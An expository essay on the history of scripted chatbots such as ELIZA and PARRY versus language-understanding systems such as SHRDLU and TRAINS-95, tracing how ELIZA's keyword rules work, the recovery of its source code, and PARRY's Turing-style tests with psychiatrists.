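# Scripted chatbots and systems built to understand: why ELIZA and PARRY impressed people more than stronger programs did

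## The claim and the two traditions behind it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person, usually in typed text. Programmers have written chatbots since the 1960s, and for most of that time they chose between two methods. In the first, they wrote a large stock of patterns and replies by hand, and the program picked a reply whenever the user's words fitted a pattern. ELIZA, which played a psychotherapist, and PARRY, which played a paranoid patient, worked this way. In the second, the program worked out what a sentence meant and answered from knowledge of a small subject area, such as a table of toy blocks or a railway timetable. In short conversations, the pattern matchers often impressed users more, and some took them for people.

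Yorick Wilks and Roberta Catizone, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, wrote in *Human-Computer Conversation* (1999) that the best performance so far in human-machine conversation had "almost certainly" come from PARRY. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby released PARRY around 1973 on the ARPA net, the forerunner of the internet. Wilks and Catizone wrote that the program "was robust, never broke down, always had something to say". Its persona, the character it played, also helped, because users could put its oddest misunderstandings down to mental illness. By their account, no program matched PARRY until the late 1990s, and the only ones that did were entrants for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program.

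Wilks and Catizone divided the programs of the 1970s into theory-driven and performance-driven ones. Their theory-driven examples were Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which discussed blocks on a table top, Barbara Grosz's program for talking through the assembly of a water pump, and a Toronto system that answered "The 6.15 to Vancouver?" with "Platform 6". Their performance-driven examples were PARRY, which had about 6,000 patterns and did not analyze syntax, and the more famous ELIZA. The theory-driven programs had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most. Nobody opened them to a public that could type freely, because their methods of analysis were "far too fragile for that", and a single word in an unexpected place could leave a program unable to interpret the sentence.

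This is the opinion of experts with a stake in the matter. Wilks and Catizone had worked on CONVERSE, the program that won the Loebner Prize in 1997, and they took its guiding idea from PARRY. They cite no trial in which the same people talked to PARRY and to SHRDLU. If the public never tried the theory-driven programs, there was no comparison in which PARRY impressed people more. The claim is also narrower than the version that usually circulates. Wilks and Catizone praised PARRY and a way of working, but they thought ELIZA far weaker and found the chatbots then on the web "of astonishingly low quality".

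Some support comes from James Allen, who belongs to the other camp. He co-wrote the work behind the Toronto train system, one of the programs on the fragile list. In his 2021 talk *Conversational Systems*, he granted that SHRDLU is easy to defeat with a remark from outside its small world, and that the trade-off between performance and theory "persists to this day". He added, as Wilks and Catizone do not, that SHRDLU embodied a theory of language that later work could show to be wrong, and in part did. Nobody can refute ELIZA in that way, because its author can answer any failure by adding a rule. Researchers who wanted to learn how language works therefore had a reason to prefer SHRDLU despite its failures.

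### Scripts and understanding

A scripted chatbot converses by matching the user's words against hand-written patterns and returning hand-written or partly filled-in replies. The patterns and replies make up its script, which is separate from the program that runs it. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) describes a script as a set of rules of the form "if some condition, then some action", triggered by keywords in the user's sentence. A canned response is a reply that somebody wrote in advance and the program returns unaltered. An understanding system, by contrast, builds a representation of what the user said and reasons or acts on it. "Understanding" here refers to this method and does not imply that the system has a mind.

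Textbooks often sort the same programs by purpose. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, separate chatbots, which aim at extended casual talk, from task-oriented systems, which help a user book a flight or find a restaurant. Historically, most scripted programs were built for chat, and most understanding systems were built for tasks. That makes the two methods hard to compare, since a difference in how people reacted may come from the method or from the kind of conversation.

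Some programs also combine the two traditions. PARRY was a little more than a bare script because it kept running values for its own fear and anger. CONVERSE had a commercial parser and databases of facts, but scripts on about 80 topics drove its conversation. Language models, which today's chatbots are built on, belong to neither tradition. They learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and nobody writes their replies or rules of meaning by hand.

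### Turing's game and the friendly chat

The usual test of whether a program seems human is older than any of these programs. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions. An interrogator has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the common modern form of the Turing test, a person converses by text and must say whether the partner is a human or a machine. That person is called the interrogator, and the partner is called the witness, a word Turing himself used.

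Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing's criterion was the comparison with the human impostor, though later writers have often treated the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark. An interrogator who guesses at random between one human and one machine will be right half the time, so a machine that only just meets the forecast is still identified correctly well above chance.

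Turing's sample questions also go beyond small talk. His interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. People who tried ELIZA or PARRY out of curiosity seldom questioned the program this way. They judged it from a short, friendly conversation, with no set task and no attempt to expose it. We may call this casual inspection.

The first Loebner contest, in 1991, came close to making casual inspection a rule. The organisers gave each program a single topic and told the judges to avoid "trickery or guile" and to respond as they would to another person. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994), a referee at the contest, attributed the results more to how easily people are fooled than to progress in computing. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, warning that unspoken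 limits on what judges may ask often lead to "drastic overestimation" of existing programs. So a program can do well under casual inspection and still be far from passing the test Turing described, even if both conversations last five minutes.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Much of the dispute is over the meaning of "robust". When Wilks and Catizone called PARRY robust, they meant that it kept going, with a passable reply to whatever the user typed. We can call this conversational robustness. Engineers who build systems for a purpose want task robustness, which means doing the right thing for real users whose wording nobody foresaw.

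In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (1996), Allen, Miller and colleagues use the word in the engineers' sense. They say that polished examples give little feeling for robustness and that "unplanned interactions with naive users" are far more revealing. Sixteen students new to their program, TRAINS-95, planned train routes with it by voice and keyboard, and reached the stated goal in 73 of 80 attempts. In *Dialogos* (1996), Albesano, Baggia and colleagues had 493 inexperienced people in Italy ring a timetable service over the public telephone network, and counted 71.7 per cent of the 1,363 calls as successful.

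Both systems had tiny domains, and Allen and colleagues admit that their success may owe more to the domain than to the theory. But both programs built a representation of what the user wanted, and ordinary people got usable answers from them three years before Wilks and Catizone published. "Far too fragile" is a fair description of the systems of the 1970s, but it needs a good deal of qualification when applied to those of 1999.

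A program can show one kind of robustness without the other in a single conversation. Chris Culy's *Comments on "Human-Computer Conversation"* reproduces an exchange in which one of the five judges in the 1997 contest tried to change the subject on CONVERSE. The program had opened with a news story about Bill Clinton. The judge asked whether it knew anything about sculpture, repeated the question, then asked whether it knew what sculpture was. Each time, the program replied at once, in fluent English, about Clinton. Its conversational robustness was perfect, but it had not answered a simple question. That judge ranked it fifth out of six, in a field of five programs and a human. The other four judges put it second or third, and it won. One of those four had been happy to talk about Clinton and placed it second. Rankings from five judges in one contest prove little, but they fit the idea that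 such a program does best with a partner who lets it lead.

Engineers also used stock replies. In one typed session with TRAINS-95, the user ran two words together, and the program answered that the question would need "a far more powerful and expensive computer than me". The user retyped the request without the slip, and the program moved the train. The stock reply kept the session going until the program could carry out the task, whereas PARRY and CONVERSE were built to produce passable replies.

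The claim is very likely true of conversational robustness, and close to true by construction, since a program with a default reply for every input cannot run out of things to say. It hardly applies to task robustness, because PARRY had no task at which its users could succeed or fail. The version worth arguing about is an intermediate one: that people who meet both kinds of program briefly and informally come away more impressed by the scripted one, and that we can learn something about the programs from this. This is hard to check because the two traditions developed separate ways of measuring success, as Wilks himself later explained in the preface to the *2010 Workshop on Companionable Dialogue Systems* (Wilks, Gambäck and Danieli, 2010). Chatbots went to Turing-style contests, funders of task systems looked at completion rates and time taken, and comparison between systems "proved difficult".

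### From ELIZA to language models

Writers date the early programs differently depending on what they count. Jurafsky and Martin date PARRY to a 1971 publication, Wilks and Catizone to its release on the network around 1973, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), a survey of social chatbots, to 1975. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Joseph Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret conversation and did not intend to invent the chatbot, although ELIZA is usually listed as the first one.

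More recently, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that interrogators judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of Turing tests with three participants. The researchers had instructed the model to adopt a persona, and its score fell sharply without one. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish and points out that Turing test results "are not properties of models alone".

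| Year | Program | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ELIZA | scripted chatbot | *From Eliza to XiaoIce* |
| 1971–73 | PARRY | scripted chatbot with variables for fear and anger | Jurafsky and Martin; Wilks and Catizone |
| 1972 | SHRDLU | understanding system for a world of blocks | Culy |
| 1977 | GUS | task system that fills in the blanks of a form | Allen |
| 1995–96 | TRAINS-95 and Dialogos | spoken understanding systems for rail travel | Allen and colleagues; Albesano and colleagues |
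| 1997 | CONVERSE | scripts with a parser and databases; Loebner winner | Wilks and Catizone |
| 2000–04 | ALICE | scripted chatbot; three Loebner wins | *From Eliza to XiaoIce* |
| 2011 | Siri | Apple's assistant for simple, separate tasks | Allen |
| 2020–21 | Winners of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for social chatbots | mainly rules, with some machine-learned parts | Allen |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 with a persona | language model | UC San Diego |

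As late as 2021, Allen could say that the largest language models had failed to beat dedicated students building rule-based programs. Within a few years this was no longer true. The claim for scripted programs therefore compares them only with their rivals from roughly the early 1970s to the early 2020s.

### What could settle the matter

The programs' code is the easiest evidence to trust. It shows how little analysis goes into a reply, but not how an audience reacts. Blind tests, such as the one in which psychiatrists tried to tell PARRY from real patients, do measure reactions, but a score no better than chance could mean either that the program was convincing or that the judges had too little to go on. Field trials of understanding systems can test Wilks and Catizone's charge that such systems are fragile. High completion rates among untrained users would count against that charge, and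 more strongly the more freely those users could speak.

Theoretical arguments about canned replies can show whether passing as human requires understanding, at least in principle. Contests before human judges compare programs directly, but the rules may favour one kind of program. Randomised experiments are stronger because interrogators are matched with witnesses by chance. If ELIZA passed for human more often than a capable modern system under those conditions, the claim would have real support, and the interrogators' reasons for their choices would then matter. Ratings from people who know they are talking to a machine measure whether they enjoyed the conversation.

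Questions with right answers are the hardest test for a scripted program. They include trick questions, which people ask to expose a machine but would rarely ask in ordinary conversation. The claim would be about ability if scripted programs kept their lead on such questions, but it is about casual inspection if they lose that lead as soon as somebody sets a task or presses a point, as the judge with the sculpture question did.

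## How ELIZA produces a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. People used it by typing on a typewriter connected to a distant computer. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the procedure step by step and includes the whole of DOCTOR, the script that made the program respond like a psychotherapist. He wanted to make the program less impressive by explaining it. Once somebody explains such a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that".

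With the procedure and the script, anyone with a little patience can work out by hand what ELIZA will reply to a given sentence.

### Keywords, patterns and templates

ELIZA reads a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords, so the program has no entry for most of the words people type. As it reads, it also swaps words that depend on who is speaking, so "I" becomes "you", "my" becomes "your", and "you" becomes "I". It swaps each word individually, without regard for grammar, before it applies any other rule.

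ELIZA works on only one phrase or sentence of the input, however much the user has typed. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it discards everything after that point if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it has not.

When a phrase contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum gives the example "I know everybody laughed at me", where both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If ELIZA responded to "I" because it came first, it would only repeat the sentence back to the user. He therefore ranked "everybody" higher, so that ELIZA could ask "WHO IN PARTICULAR ARE YOU THINKING OF". He reasoned that people who talk about "everybody" or "always" usually have a specific person or event in mind. In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" have the highest rank, 50. Mentioning either brings a question such as "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU", which treats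 the subject most likely to break the illusion as another of the user's troubles.

Next, ELIZA splits the phrase with a pattern, which Weizenbaum calls a decomposition rule. In his example, a foreigner with a good ear but little English hears "It seems that you hate me" and understands only "you" and "me". The pattern `(0 YOU 0 ME)`, in which 0 stands for any number of words, cuts the sentence into four pieces: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A template, or reassembly rule, then builds the reply. In `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`, the 3 stands for the third piece, so the reply is "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". The rules would work the same way with any other word in third place, even a nonsense word. DOCTOR uses the pattern `(0 I 0 YOU)` instead, because ELIZA has already swapped the pronouns by that stage.

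Each keyword has a list of patterns, which ELIZA tries in order until one fits. Most lists end with a pattern loose enough to fit any phrase containing the keyword. Each pattern has several templates, and ELIZA uses them all in turn before repeating any. Some keywords share another keyword's replies, which saves the scriptwriter work. For example, "how" and "when" use the replies for "what", the first of which is "WHY DO YOU ASK". The instruction NEWKEY makes the program drop one keyword and try the next.

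### Two inputs traced

Early in the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA finds no keyword before the comma, so it drops "Well". The next keyword is "my", which has rank 2. ELIZA changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". The first pattern for "my" matches only sentences with a family word such as "mother" or "father", and DOCTOR does not list "boyfriend" as one. The second pattern, `(0 YOUR 0)`, fits, and its third piece is "BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The first template for this pattern is `(YOUR 3)`, which puts "YOUR" before the third piece, so ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". ELIZA has only removed one word and changed two, but the reply could be a therapist quietly repeating a telling remark.

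Whenever "my" is the winning keyword, ELIZA also uses one of four special templates to make a second reply, which it stores for later without showing the user. Here the template was `(DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3)`.

Twelve inputs later the user types one word, "Bullies." It is not a keyword, so no pattern applies. ELIZA usually answers such input with a canned response that suits almost anything, such as "PLEASE GO ON" or "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY". This time it takes out the oldest stored remark and asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come to the session. This is the most impressive moment in the conversation because the program seems to have connected bullies with a domineering boyfriend.

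Weizenbaum's article says only that such a memory returns when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, identifies the mechanism in the program's recovered source code. A counter repeatedly runs from 1 to 4, and ELIZA brings back a stored remark if it finds no keyword while the counter is at 4. The programmer Anthony Hay reports in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the choice among the four special templates, which Weizenbaum called random, depends on a number computed from the last word of the input, which was "here" in the boyfriend remark; ELIZA did not use the meaning of "bullies" at any stage.

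The user's remarks about her parents show ELIZA rotating through its templates. Four of her remarks match a single pattern, and ELIZA answers them with that pattern's four templates, in the order in which DOCTOR lists them. Her first mention of her mother brings "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY". When she says that her mother takes care of her, ELIZA asks "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU". "My father" gets "YOUR FATHER", and a later remark that he is afraid of everybody gets "WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER". A reader may see in this sequence a therapist who asks a question, listens, and returns to the father when the time is right.

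### Where the rules go wrong

Near the end of the conversation, the user types "You are afraid of me." Suppose somebody opened a new conversation with the tag question "You are afraid of me, aren't you". By the published rules, ELIZA finds the keyword "you", reaches the comma and discards "aren't you". The pattern `(0 I ARE 0)` fits what remains, and the reply is "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM AFRAID OF YOU". The reply reads well enough, although the program has discarded the two words that made the sentence a question.

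If the user leaves out the comma, as people often do when typing, ELIZA discards nothing. After the swaps, the input reads "I ARE AFRAID OF YOU AREN'T I". Everything after "ARE" becomes the fourth piece. ELIZA inserts all of it into the template and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM AFRAID OF YOU AREN'T I".

A fluent reply that reverses the user's meaning can be worse than a garbled one. DOCTOR has a pattern for "you are" followed, after any number of words, by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". In the published conversation, it produces the sympathetic reply "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". But any words can fill the gap, so "I am not sad" will produce "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD".

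Such failures also occur when the program runs. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) restored an early version and, in *ELIZA Reanimated*, describe typing "your spoon is too big" several times to see the templates rotate. They got "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG", then "ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG". Each template needed a noun but received most of a sentence, and the program cannot detect the difference.

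The program and script show that DOCTOR does not work out the grammar of a sentence, look up facts, or compare what the user says with earlier remarks. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is the ability "to draw valid conclusions" from what one hears, not the ability to keep a conversation going. To draw such conclusions, a program must at least keep some of what it is told, but ELIZA discards every input except a few remarks containing "my". Weizenbaum's example is a man who says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife. He thought a better program should tentatively infer that the man was widowed or divorced, whereas DOCTOR treats "wife" like any other family word.

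He added two qualifications. First, a script does contain some knowledge of the world. The rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking for a particular person rests on the scriptwriter's guess about how people talk, which the program cannot revise. Second, he believed that part of the limit lay in the ELIZA program itself, whatever script it ran. This second claim now needs qualifying. On the page for *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, Hay reports that he helped to show that the 1966 program is Turing complete, meaning that with a suitable script and enough time and memory, it could carry out any computation. So a script could in principle do far more than DOCTOR does, and what we can rule out from the text applies to the program and script together.

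### Why the program played a therapist

Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role for a practical reason. He needed a kind of two-person conversation in which one person may "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world", and he found few besides the psychiatric interview. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In a later remark that Lane and colleagues quote, Weizenbaum said that nobody wonders why a psychiatrist, such a clever man, does not know about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, because he wants to hear what the patient has to say.

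This meant the programmer did not have to store any explicit information about boats, fishing fleets or anything else. It also gave the replies a natural form, because DOCTOR imitates the followers of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who often repeat a patient's words back to the patient, and the program does little else. Weizenbaum noted that ELIZA worked best when users were told at the start to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. This instruction steered them away from questions of fact. DOCTOR also has stock evasions for several other awkward subjects. It replies that it is "NOT INTERESTED IN NAMES", and if the user types "Deutsch" or "Italiano" it apologises for speaking only English.

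The imitation of therapy did not have to be good. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* reproduces a recollection by Jeff Barnett, who worked in the 1960s at SDC, a research contractor that had its own copy of the program. Two visiting psychology professors laughed at DOCTOR and kept calling it perfect, by which they meant perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy. Barnett wrote this down in 2014, so the wording may have been embellished, but it illustrates how quickly someone who knew real therapy could see through the persona.

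The setting served what Weizenbaum called one of ELIZA's principal objectives so far, "the concealment of its lack of understanding". To become a useful partner, a program would have to reveal what it had misunderstood so that the user could correct the mistake. The train-planning and timetable systems of the 1990s had to work more in this way, because a wrong guess about a destination would spoil the task.

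### The listing in the archive

For more than fifty years, historians had the article and the DOCTOR script but not the program's code, which Weizenbaum never published. Many people believed that he had written it in Lisp, the favourite language of artificial intelligence research. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular copy of ELIZA in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the source code among Weizenbaum's papers, in a folder labelled "Computer Conversations". It was written in MAD-SLIP, which combined a general programming language of the time with Weizenbaum's own routines for handling lists. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) gives the program's length as 411 lines.

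To run the program, Lane and colleagues then typed in the code by hand, because text-recognition software could not handle it, and loaded it on an emulator of the IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used. The program and its supporting routines came to about 2,600 lines. The team wrote replacements for several missing routines, inferring what one of them did from the code that called it. A single wrong character made the program crash at the first remark. On 21 December 2024 it answered "Men are all alike" with "IN WHAT WAY", as in the published conversation.

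The recovered program is slightly older than the one in the article. It lacks NEWKEY and the list of runner-up keywords, and it cannot follow some of the links between rules. The team had no sample conversation for the early scripts printed with it, so they gave it a corrected copy of the 1966 script and compared its output with the published conversation. The output matched except in two places. The team had to change "I'm" to "I am" in one remark because the old version could not handle the contraction. The remark "You are like my father in some ways" produced a fragment of code, "= DIT", where Weizenbaum's user had received a question.

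The restored program also crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", even though the DOCTOR script is meant to have a reply for any input. Nobody has found the later code, so it is unknown whether the bug was still there in 1966.

Weizenbaum's article is wrong about where ELIZA cuts sentences. He wrote that it cuts them at commas and full stops, but the recovered code also cuts them at "but". Marino and Berry report that the published conversation is impossible without this extra cut. One remark begins "You are not very aggressive but I think", and ELIZA replies only to the part before "but". Otherwise, the template would have copied the rest of the sentence into the reply, much as it does with a tag question.

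Two earlier versions of DOCTOR came with the listing, and Hay (2024) compared them with the published one. The number of replies for "what" grew from three in the older draft to nine in the next. Weizenbaum also removed a general rule for "why" that reused the user's words, and sent those questions to the list for "what" instead. The old rule would have turned "Why is the sky blue" into "WHY DO YOU THINK IS THE SKY BLUE". With the new rule, the program answers "WHY DO YOU ASK", a canned response that is always grammatical because it reuses none of the user's words. Hay sees the drafts as a series of small steps towards hiding how little the program understood, "almost as if it was built without a plan".

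### More than a therapist

Most people use the name ELIZA for the therapist, but the therapist was DOCTOR, one of many scripts ELIZA could run. In 1967, Weizenbaum described ELIZA as an actor who depends on a script for his lines (quoted in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*). By 1966 he had scripts in English, Welsh and German. *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026) prints the recovered code and scripts that had been missing for decades. Ciston, Berry and colleagues distinguish at least five versions of ELIZA, and their summary of the book describes a chatbot inside "a conversational programming environment".

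| Version | What sets it apart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1965a | Cuts sentences at commas and full stops only | Flowcharts in the MIT archive |
| 1965b | Also cuts at "but"; lets the user edit the script during a conversation; no NEWKEY | The recovered listing |
| 1966 | Adds NEWKEY and a list of runner-up keywords | Weizenbaum's article |
| 1967 | Handles scripts in more elaborate ways | A second article by Weizenbaum; surviving scripts |
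| 1968 and later | More elaborate programming within scripts | Descriptions, scripts and a manual; source code lost |

Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because a "teacher" could improve its language by editing its rules. In the recovered version, a user can type a plus sign to leave the conversation and inspect, add or replace rules. Lane and colleagues taught it to answer greetings this way. After their first attempt, it answered "hi there you fun program you" with "HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I".

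Later scripts had other purposes. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) list ARITHM, a mathematics tutor; SPACKS, which discussed a poem about the concentration camp at Belsen; and YAPYAP, which psychiatric researchers used at Massachusetts General Hospital. They report that teachers at MIT and Harvard used the later versions. *ELIZA Version Variation* adds a parody of President Nixon's way of speaking, written by a student who later became a professor at MIT. It also names more than a dozen scripts, including PHOTON and FRANCE, for which neither text nor output survives. In 1968 Paul Hayward wrote a manual for teachers who wanted to write their own scripts. The version it describes was much expanded from the original, and its scripts could apparently contain ordinary program code.

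All this supports Shrager's view of ELIZA as a platform for research. It also narrows the question of why ELIZA impressed people, because the reputation for seeming human belongs to DOCTOR. DOCTOR had the advantage of a role without right answers, while a mathematics tutor has to know whether an answer is right and cannot meet every question with "WHY DO YOU ASK". When Berry and colleagues call ELIZA "a sophisticated platform", they are describing the system for writing and running scripts. Nothing in the recovered code makes the 1966 therapist deeper than its rules suggest.

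### Copies without a memory

Few people who have tried ELIZA have used Weizenbaum's own program. Soon after the article appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm that later built the ARPANET, wrote a version in Lisp from the published description, and it spread over the network to other researchers. Shrager wrote another version in BASIC, the simple language of early home computers. The magazine *Creative Computing* printed it in 1977, just as those computers came on sale. It filled only a couple of pages, and hobbyists typed it in. Lane and colleagues trace hundreds of further copies to it.

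ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* compares 27 programs from 1965 to 2025, including the original, by checking each for 13 features. Cosell's version and several others have the full design. Most of the BASIC versions, and many in newer languages such as Python and JavaScript, lack parts of it, typically the ranking of keywords, the store of earlier remarks, and matching that goes back and tries another way to split a sentence. The family tree drawn from these features is less reliable than the list of missing features, because the analysis placed a file-handling program unrelated to conversation, which the project had included as a check, inside the ELIZA family.

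A copy of ELIZA without stored remarks could not have asked about the boyfriend after "Bullies", and one without keyword ranks responds to whichever keyword its code happens to check first. People who met ELIZA on a home computer may therefore have thought less of it than Weizenbaum's users did. *Eliza, Part 2* (2011) finds the sample conversation from *Creative Computing* much less compelling than the famous one, partly because the program was weaker and partly because the person typing was teasing it. A comparison between ELIZA and another system therefore needs to specify which version of ELIZA was used and what its users thought they were doing.

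### The missing users

The famous conversation is doubtful evidence of how people behaved. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed it for the article, or at least greatly cleaned up a real one. Marino and Berry found handwritten changes on copies of it, and a second, duller conversation that Weizenbaum had submitted with the article. They do not believe he made up the exchange, and suggest he used it to adjust the program until the replies sounded better. The restored program shows that ELIZA could produce nearly all of the replies. But if Weizenbaum chose or polished the user's lines, those lines suited his rules.

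Shrager and his colleagues found printouts of ordinary users' conversations with ELIZA in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. The printouts come from an experiment, published in 1967, in which people conversed with ELIZA running a modified script. As far as the team knows, these are the only surviving conversations between the original program and real people.

Weizenbaum knew that ELIZA's rules could not explain how users reacted to it. He wrote that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, or what anyone had told them beforehand. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, and asked what design would make it "more nearly rigorous and airtight". He also proposed experiments in which people would believe that a person in another room was typing the replies. The experimenter would make the script worse step by step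 to find when they stopped believing this.

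## PARRY and the psychiatrists' blind tests

PARRY's creator, Kenneth Colby, ran several experiments at Stanford University in the early 1970s that closely resembled those Weizenbaum had proposed. His interviewers believed they were questioning hospital patients, and for one experiment his group deliberately made the program worse. Shieber calls PARRY perhaps the first program to undergo a controlled experiment modelled on the Turing test. Psychiatrists who read its interviews could not tell them from interviews with real patients. Wilks and Catizone call this "a very striking demonstration", though they add that such results are never statistically watertight.

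Colby wanted PARRY to implement a theory of paranoia. According to *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, many psychiatrists of the time believed that people become paranoid to protect themselves from shame and humiliation, which they do by blaming others. In Colby's version of the theory, a paranoid person searches everything they hear for hostile intent, and PARRY does the same with every sentence it receives.

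### How PARRY chooses a reply

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) outlines the 1971 version of PARRY. The program accepts one typed sentence at a time, compares it with stored patterns of words and phrases, and sorts it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral.

Malevolent sentences threaten mental or physical harm. Mental harm includes open insults ("You are mentally ill"), implied insults ("How is your sex life?") and attempts to control the patient ("You belong in a hospital"). Physical threats include a warning of electric shocks and "Does the Mafia know you are here?", which hints that somebody else might attack. Benevolent sentences are friendly to PARRY or accept its stories.

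The program also keeps three running values, fear, anger and mistrust. Mental harm raises anger and a physical threat raises fear. PARRY calculates mistrust from the other two, so it rises with either. All three fall after a benevolent or neutral sentence.

If an interviewer asks a few neutral questions and then types "You are mentally ill," PARRY's values for anger and mistrust rise. Fear does not, because nobody has threatened an attack. If anger is now high and the other two values are moderate, PARRY takes its reply from a list of hostile counter-attacks that includes "Do you know what you are doing?" If the interviewer goes on to ask whether the Mafia knows the patient is here, fear rises and pushes mistrust higher. "I believe what you say is true" then lowers all three values. DOCTOR has no such state. Apart from rotating its templates, it answers a question the same way whether or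 not the user has just been rude.

PARRY picks each reply from lists of complete, prepared sentences, based on the type of input, the current topic, the topics already covered and the three values. The replies have simple purposes, such as hitting back or withdrawing after an attack, inviting kindness, and answering neutral questions factually. If the program recognises nothing in the input, it responds with a request for clarification, continues with the current topic or starts a new one.

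Colby's group could run a strong or a weak version of PARRY. The strong version has delusions about the Mafia, and its values rise faster, while the weak version only hints at suspicion. Both reset to the same starting values before each psychiatrist's interview.

The group kept rebuilding the program, and Wilks and Catizone do not say which version had the 6,000 or so patterns they report. Early versions always answered "Hello" with "Hi". By the time of Colby's *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974), one module recognised the input and another chose the response, using stored beliefs and intentions as well as the emotional values. The program also built up an estimate of how competent and helpful the interviewer was. These changes brought PARRY somewhat closer to the understanding systems, but it still did not analyse grammar. Colby thought programs that did were "too fragile" for live interviews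 in unrestricted English, and Wilks and Catizone made the same criticism 25 years later.

### PARRY talks to DOCTOR

On 18 September 1972, somebody at the University of California, Los Angeles, connected PARRY, running at Stanford, to a version of DOCTOR at the computing firm BBN. Cerf (1973) published the conversation as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*, number 439 in the Requests for Comments, the notes that the network's builders circulated among themselves. He offered it "for your entertainment", and somebody added comments in the margin.

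The transcript contains the story that PARRY tries to tell its interviewers. PARRY says that people get on its nerves and that it went to the Bay Meadows racetrack a while ago, and it complains of crooked gambling there. Later it explains that it beat up a bookmaker who did not pay, and that it thought he might use his underworld friends to take revenge. Then it asks whether DOCTOR has "ever really thought about the MAFIA".

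DOCTOR's all-purpose prompts, such as "Please go on", are enough to keep the story going, but neither program can detect when the conversation is repeating itself. PARRY prints "I went to the races" six times, and after the fourth the commentator calls it the most persistent and patient paranoid he has ever encountered.

The two programs make different mistakes. DOCTOR reuses PARRY's words ungrammatically, as in "Oh? I enough about that?" and "Do you wish that you trust I?" PARRY's sentences are grammatical because a person wrote them in full, but some have nothing to do with the question. When DOCTOR asks why PARRY does not understand its motives, PARRY answers "Shouldn't I be?", to which the commentator responds with three question marks.

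PARRY tells DOCTOR that it has "a one-track mind" and complains several more times that DOCTOR repeats itself. An evasive patient could say the same to almost any interviewer who persisted, so the complaint will usually seem to fit, and here it reads like a shrewd judgment of DOCTOR's rules.

The exchange was a joke between engineers, and nobody was judging whether either program was human. ELIZAGen's *PARRY Parries Again* reports that Bernie Cosell's Lisp version of ELIZA, which he wrote at BBN, works on modern computers, so a rerun could come much closer to the original pairing.

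### Eight psychiatrists at the teletype

About a year earlier, a psychiatrist had asked PARRY what it meant by a remark about the underworld, and PARRY had replied, "Shouldn't I be?" The psychiatrist thought he was talking to a patient, and he blamed his own question. "This question didn't work too well," he commented, and went on with the interview.

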